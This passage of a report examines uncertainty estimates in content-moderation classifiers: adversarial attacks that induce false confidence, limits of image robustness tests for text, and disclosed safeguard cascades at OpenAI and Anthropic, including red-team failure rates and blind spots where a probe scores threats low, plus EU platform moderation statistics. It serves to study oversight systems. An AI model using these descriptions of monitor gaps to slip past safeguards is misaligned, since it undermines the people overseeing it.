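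Most networks remained underconfident even after the false-confidence attack, and Ledda and colleagues count this as evidence of protection. In a system with a fixed threshold, however, underconfidence also sends more ordinary traffic to human review than necessary. C11, the most accurate network under attack, was underconfident by 27 points when it was not being attacked.

The test with unfamiliar images more closely resembles deferral. For six of the networks, the researchers added 800 images from ten CIFAR-100 classes to the 8,000 familiar ones and tried to make the new classes look familiar. Before the attack, entropy detected them with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.84. At the largest permitted change, five networks scored 0.64 to 0.68, while C14 fell to 0.35. When the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, C14 fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. A test with only obviously strange inputs would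 therefore have made C14 look safe, although it failed on new classes that resemble the familiar ones. A new code word for a known kind of threat is more like those classes than like the digits.

None of these tables includes an undefended network, so the experiments don't directly measure how much adversarial training helped. Ledda and colleagues rely on their earlier finding that small changes to unfamiliar images can make an undefended network assign them less uncertainty than any familiar image. The distilled student's AUROC of 5.1% in the false-confidence test also suggests that the benefit is large, although that test used different networks and images.

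This seems to conflict with the minor effect Kopetzki and colleagues found, but their adversarial training barely made the predictions robust either. At a change of 0.5, it raised the distilled student's accuracy from 20.5% to only 23.6%, while the CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench kept 49% to 71% accuracy against larger changes. The two studies are compatible if uncertainty becomes robust only when the predictions do. However, the RobustBench tests measured the entropy of single networks, which is total uncertainty, so they do not show whether adversarial training would protect the disagreement within an ensemble or a student's copy of it.

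### From pixels to words

Image tests limit the size of the change to an image as a substitute for checking that its meaning is unchanged. If no colour value changes by more than a few steps, a photograph of a frog still shows a frog, so the correct answer stays the same. Text has no equally good substitute. Adding the word "not" can reverse a message's meaning by changing only a few characters, while a paraphrase can preserve the meaning even if every word is different.

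The certificates therefore have no direct equivalent for messages. A language model converts words into lists of numbers, and an operator could certify a region around those numbers. But most points in that region don't correspond to any actual text, and a paraphrase of the same threat may lie far outside it.

The effect sizes may not carry over to text either. Image attacks can adjust thousands of pixel values by tiny amounts, whereas a person writing a message has to choose whole characters or words and usually can't see the classifier's scores. This might make text classifiers harder to manipulate. But the writer doesn't have to stay close to any existing message, so a test that limits the size of the change could make a text classifier look safer than it is.

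The image results apply most directly to platforms that also classify uploaded photographs. For text, they mainly show that good uncertainty estimates on ordinary inputs are no evidence of good estimates under attack. Neither distillation loss rewards the student for giving similar outputs to similar inputs, so the operator has to test for this separately.

A fair test for text would need people to confirm that each altered message is still as harmful or harmless as the original. The operator could then run the same messages through the ensemble, a distribution-distilled student and a mean-distilled student, all with the same review budget. Suppose the distribution-distilled student classifies 100 of 500 altered threats as harmless, and its uncertainty score sends 40 of those to review. The other 60 go uncorrected because of false confidence. If the mean-distilled student also leaves 60 uncorrected,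 learning the ensemble's spread has not helped against these attacks. The operator could measure false doubt by counting the altered harmless messages sent to review.

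## What deployed moderation and misuse systems disclose

The experiments so far mostly assume that an operator ranks cases by uncertainty and sends the most uncertain ones to a person. In the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic have described publicly, by contrast, a model that uses less compute passes some cases to a more capable model because of their topic or because they score high for harm. Social media platforms in the European Union publish how much content they remove without human review, but little about how they choose which cases people review.

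### Escalation by topic at OpenAI

A system card is a developer's public account of how it tested and safeguarded a model. OpenAI's July 2025 system card, *ChatGPT Agent*, covers an agent that browses the web and carries out tasks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it added the safeguards it requires for models that can.

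The first stage is a fast classifier that estimates only whether user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers are about biology. The system passes any content it flags to a reasoning model, which places the content in a taxonomy of biological threats to decide whether the user may see it. A harmless homework question about photosynthesis therefore goes to the reasoning model.

OpenAI set the first classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. On test data resembling live traffic, the classifier caught 96.0%, and 73.7% of what it flagged was about biology. The reasoning model therefore receives about 0.96/0.737 = 1.3 items for every biology item in the traffic. If 2% of traffic concerned biology, the reasoning model would receive about 2.6% of all traffic.

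The reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in OpenAI's test, and 64.7% of what it flagged was dangerous. At those rates, for every 1,000 dangerous items, it would miss 162 and wrongly flag about 457 others. The model should do better on ordinary traffic, because OpenAI filled this test with borderline cases and cases that an earlier version had missed.

Borderline cases like these would be natural candidates for deferral to a person, but OpenAI favours catching dangerous content and accepts that the system will sometimes block safe uses. People later review accounts instead of single messages. OpenAI scans conversations for possible violations, and biothreat experts help identify users it should ban. This delay is easier to accept because OpenAI expects that anyone using the agent to cause severe harm would need weeks or months of persistent use, whereas a threat posted on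 a social network can do its damage within minutes. In describing account review, OpenAI does not give the number of cases or a rule for selecting them.

OpenAI's later documents keep the same general approach. The *GPT-5* system card puts gpt-5-thinking in the same high-risk category for biology and chemistry, and *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes real-time classifiers for text, images and audio combined with human review.

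### Escalation by score at Anthropic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that stops the chatbot Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe, which computes a harm score as a weighted sum of numbers inside the chatbot's network. The chatbot calculates those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

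If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system passes the exchange to a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier reads the reply together with the user's message. The final score combines the logits of both models:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

If the final score is too high, the system refuses. No person takes part in the decision.

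Anthropic ran the system on live traffic for a month from 1 December 2025 as a shadow deployment, scoring traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%, or about one refusal for every 110 escalations. A second model makes the volume of escalations manageable. On a service with ten million exchanges a day, people would need about 570 eight-hour shifts to read each day's escalations at thirty seconds each.

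If running the second classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, an earlier version of the system took 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. Its first stage, a small language model, used about a third of a unit and escalated about 10% of traffic to the second classifier, so the first stage accounted for 77% of the total. With the probe, the first stage uses almost no compute and the total is about 0.055 units, which agrees with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

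The table compares four of Anthropic's systems. An exchange classifier reads the reply in the context of the user's message, whereas the previous generation checked the two separately. The last column comes from red-teaming, in which people try to get past the safeguards.

| System | Compute, relative to previous generation | Refusals on live traffic | Serious failures per 1,000 red-team queries |
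|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small model, then larger classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The evidence for lower compute use is much stronger than the evidence for fewer failures. The last system in the table had one serious failure in about 198,000 queries. If its true failure rate were the same as the single exchange classifier's, it would have had one failure or none about half the time. It also refuses slightly more than the two systems above it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals from the 0.38% published for the original classifiers. The drop from the previous generation in the table is about a third.

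A cascade like this also weakens the case for distilling an ensemble to save compute. Running five classifiers of the second-stage size on only the escalated 5.5% of traffic would take 5 × 0.055 = 0.275 times the compute of running one on all traffic, less than the earlier two-stage system. An operator with a good probe might therefore be able to run the whole ensemble. But neither the ensemble nor a distilled student would run on the other 94.5% of traffic, which would include the overlooked threat if the probe also scored it low.

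### High scores and uncertain scores

Anthropic's probe escalates every exchange above its threshold, including those it scores as almost certainly harmful. Under the earlier cost rule, the system would block those cases itself and defer only cases with scores within a band. With a low threshold, the probe also escalates middling scores, so the two approaches select many of the same cases.

They differ most on low-scoring messages. Suppose four members of an ensemble give a message a harm probability of 0.01 and the fifth gives it 0.30. The average is 0.068, so a system that escalates everything above 0.2 lets it through. Its knowledge uncertainty is 0.12 bits, compared with 0.003 for the ambiguous insult, so a queue ranked by disagreement would put it well ahead.

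Anthropic calls its combination of probe and classifier an ensemble, but the system uses only the weighted average of their scores. Suppose the probe gives one escalated exchange a logit of 2 and the classifier gives it −4, while both give another exchange −0.7. Both exchanges get a final score of −0.7, although the models disagree only on the first. That disagreement might be informative, because Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. An operator could record the gap between the two scores with almost no extra computation and test whether it predicts mistakes.

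### How much platforms remove without a person

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to disclose information much more regularly than AI developers do in their voluntary documents. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, platforms must publish reports on their moderation, including the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million EU users, must report every six months and describe their moderation teams' qualifications and languages. A standard template has applied since July 2025. According to Kieran Maynard's summary, it requires the volume of automated and human actions, as well as accuracy, precision and recall by service and language.

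Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

People therefore took part in about 6.1 million removals, or roughly 1,640 per moderator in six months. That is about 13 per working day, or less than seven minutes of work at thirty seconds each. Moderators presumably spend most of their time on other work, such as handling complaints and checking posts they decide to leave up. The automated share of removals is thus not enough to estimate the review budget, which also depends on how many posts people checked and left up.

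Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the second half of 2025, 93.8% of them automatically, and that 97.6% of the automated decisions were later confirmed as accurate. The remaining 2.4% would be about 2.5 million wrong decisions, or nearly 14,000 a day. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, when the company counted 27.8 million removals. The lower accuracy in the second half may not mean that the classifiers got worse, because TikTok included comments for the first time in that period.

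An accuracy rate for removals also leaves out harmful posts that stayed up. If a platform removed only the most blatant 10% of harmful posts, nearly all its removals would be correct, but it would miss the other 90%. Recall measures the share of harmful posts removed, but the platform has to check a sample of the posts it left up to estimate it.

TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, including 152.6 million by automation, and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Reinstatements equal 4.8% of removals, about twice the error rate for automated decisions in the EU. But the two figures cover different regions and kinds of content, and people may have removed some of the reinstated videos.

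Comparisons between platforms need similar care. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the first standardised reports of eight large platforms against 630 million entries in a public EU database of moderation decisions. Every platform had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. They also cite earlier research which found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation but did not mark the same actions as fully automated in the database. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) notes that the reports and the database now use the same content categories, which makes such mismatches easier to find.

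### Human review after a complaint

The Act's clearest requirement for human involvement applies after a platform has acted. Under Article 20 (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman), platforms must have suitably qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints and may not leave those decisions entirely to automated systems. If a complaint shows that a decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. It must also tell the user the reasons for its decision on the complaint and how to take the dispute to an outside body.

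This rule allows a platform to remove a post automatically, provided that staff supervise the decision on any complaint. It does not specify how closely they must examine each case. Under the rule, user complaints determine which cases get human attention, regardless of the classifier's score or uncertainty, so a mistake that nobody complains about need not get any.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions within platforms and that platforms reversed 30% of them. A 30% reversal rate is compatible with a low overall error rate. Suppose a platform makes 1,000 removals and 24 are wrong, matching TikTok's 2.4%. If users appeal 12 of the wrong removals and 28 of the correct ones, and the platform reverses only the wrong ones, it reverses 12 of 40 appealed removals, or 30%.

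Appeals produce labels that an operator could use to recalibrate a classifier, but they are a biased sample. In this example, a classifier trained only on appealed cases would learn that 30% of removals are wrong instead of 2.4%. The operator would also have few labels for users who give up or don't know they can appeal. Access to appeals may also be poor. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (EU Reporter, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

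Outside bodies disagree with platforms even more often. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases, according to the Commission. These are unusually contested cases, so the figure does not measure how often moderators are wrong. It does suggest that platform verdicts are a poor gold standard for judging a classifier on the hardest cases. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, notes in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that its decisions do not bind platforms.

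### The missing distilled ensemble

Anthropic's probe comes closest to a student trained on an ensemble. Cunningham and colleagues distilled it from a larger classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, by training it on that classifier's probabilities. But they used only one teacher, so there was no disagreement between teachers for the probe to learn. They also found that hard labels worked about as well, much as unsoftened teacher probabilities added little in the study of encrypted traffic.

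None of these documents describes distilling an ensemble for its uncertainty, or sending a case to a person because a model is uncertain. Deployed systems may still do either without disclosing it. OpenAI says that its system card summarises an internal report and omits details that could help attackers. Platforms also describe their systems in broad terms. Automattic's *Digital Services Act* page, for example, says that Tumblr combines machine-learning classification with human judgement. A platform could already use a distilled student model to order its review queue, and its published automation rate, accuracy and number of moderators would not reveal this.
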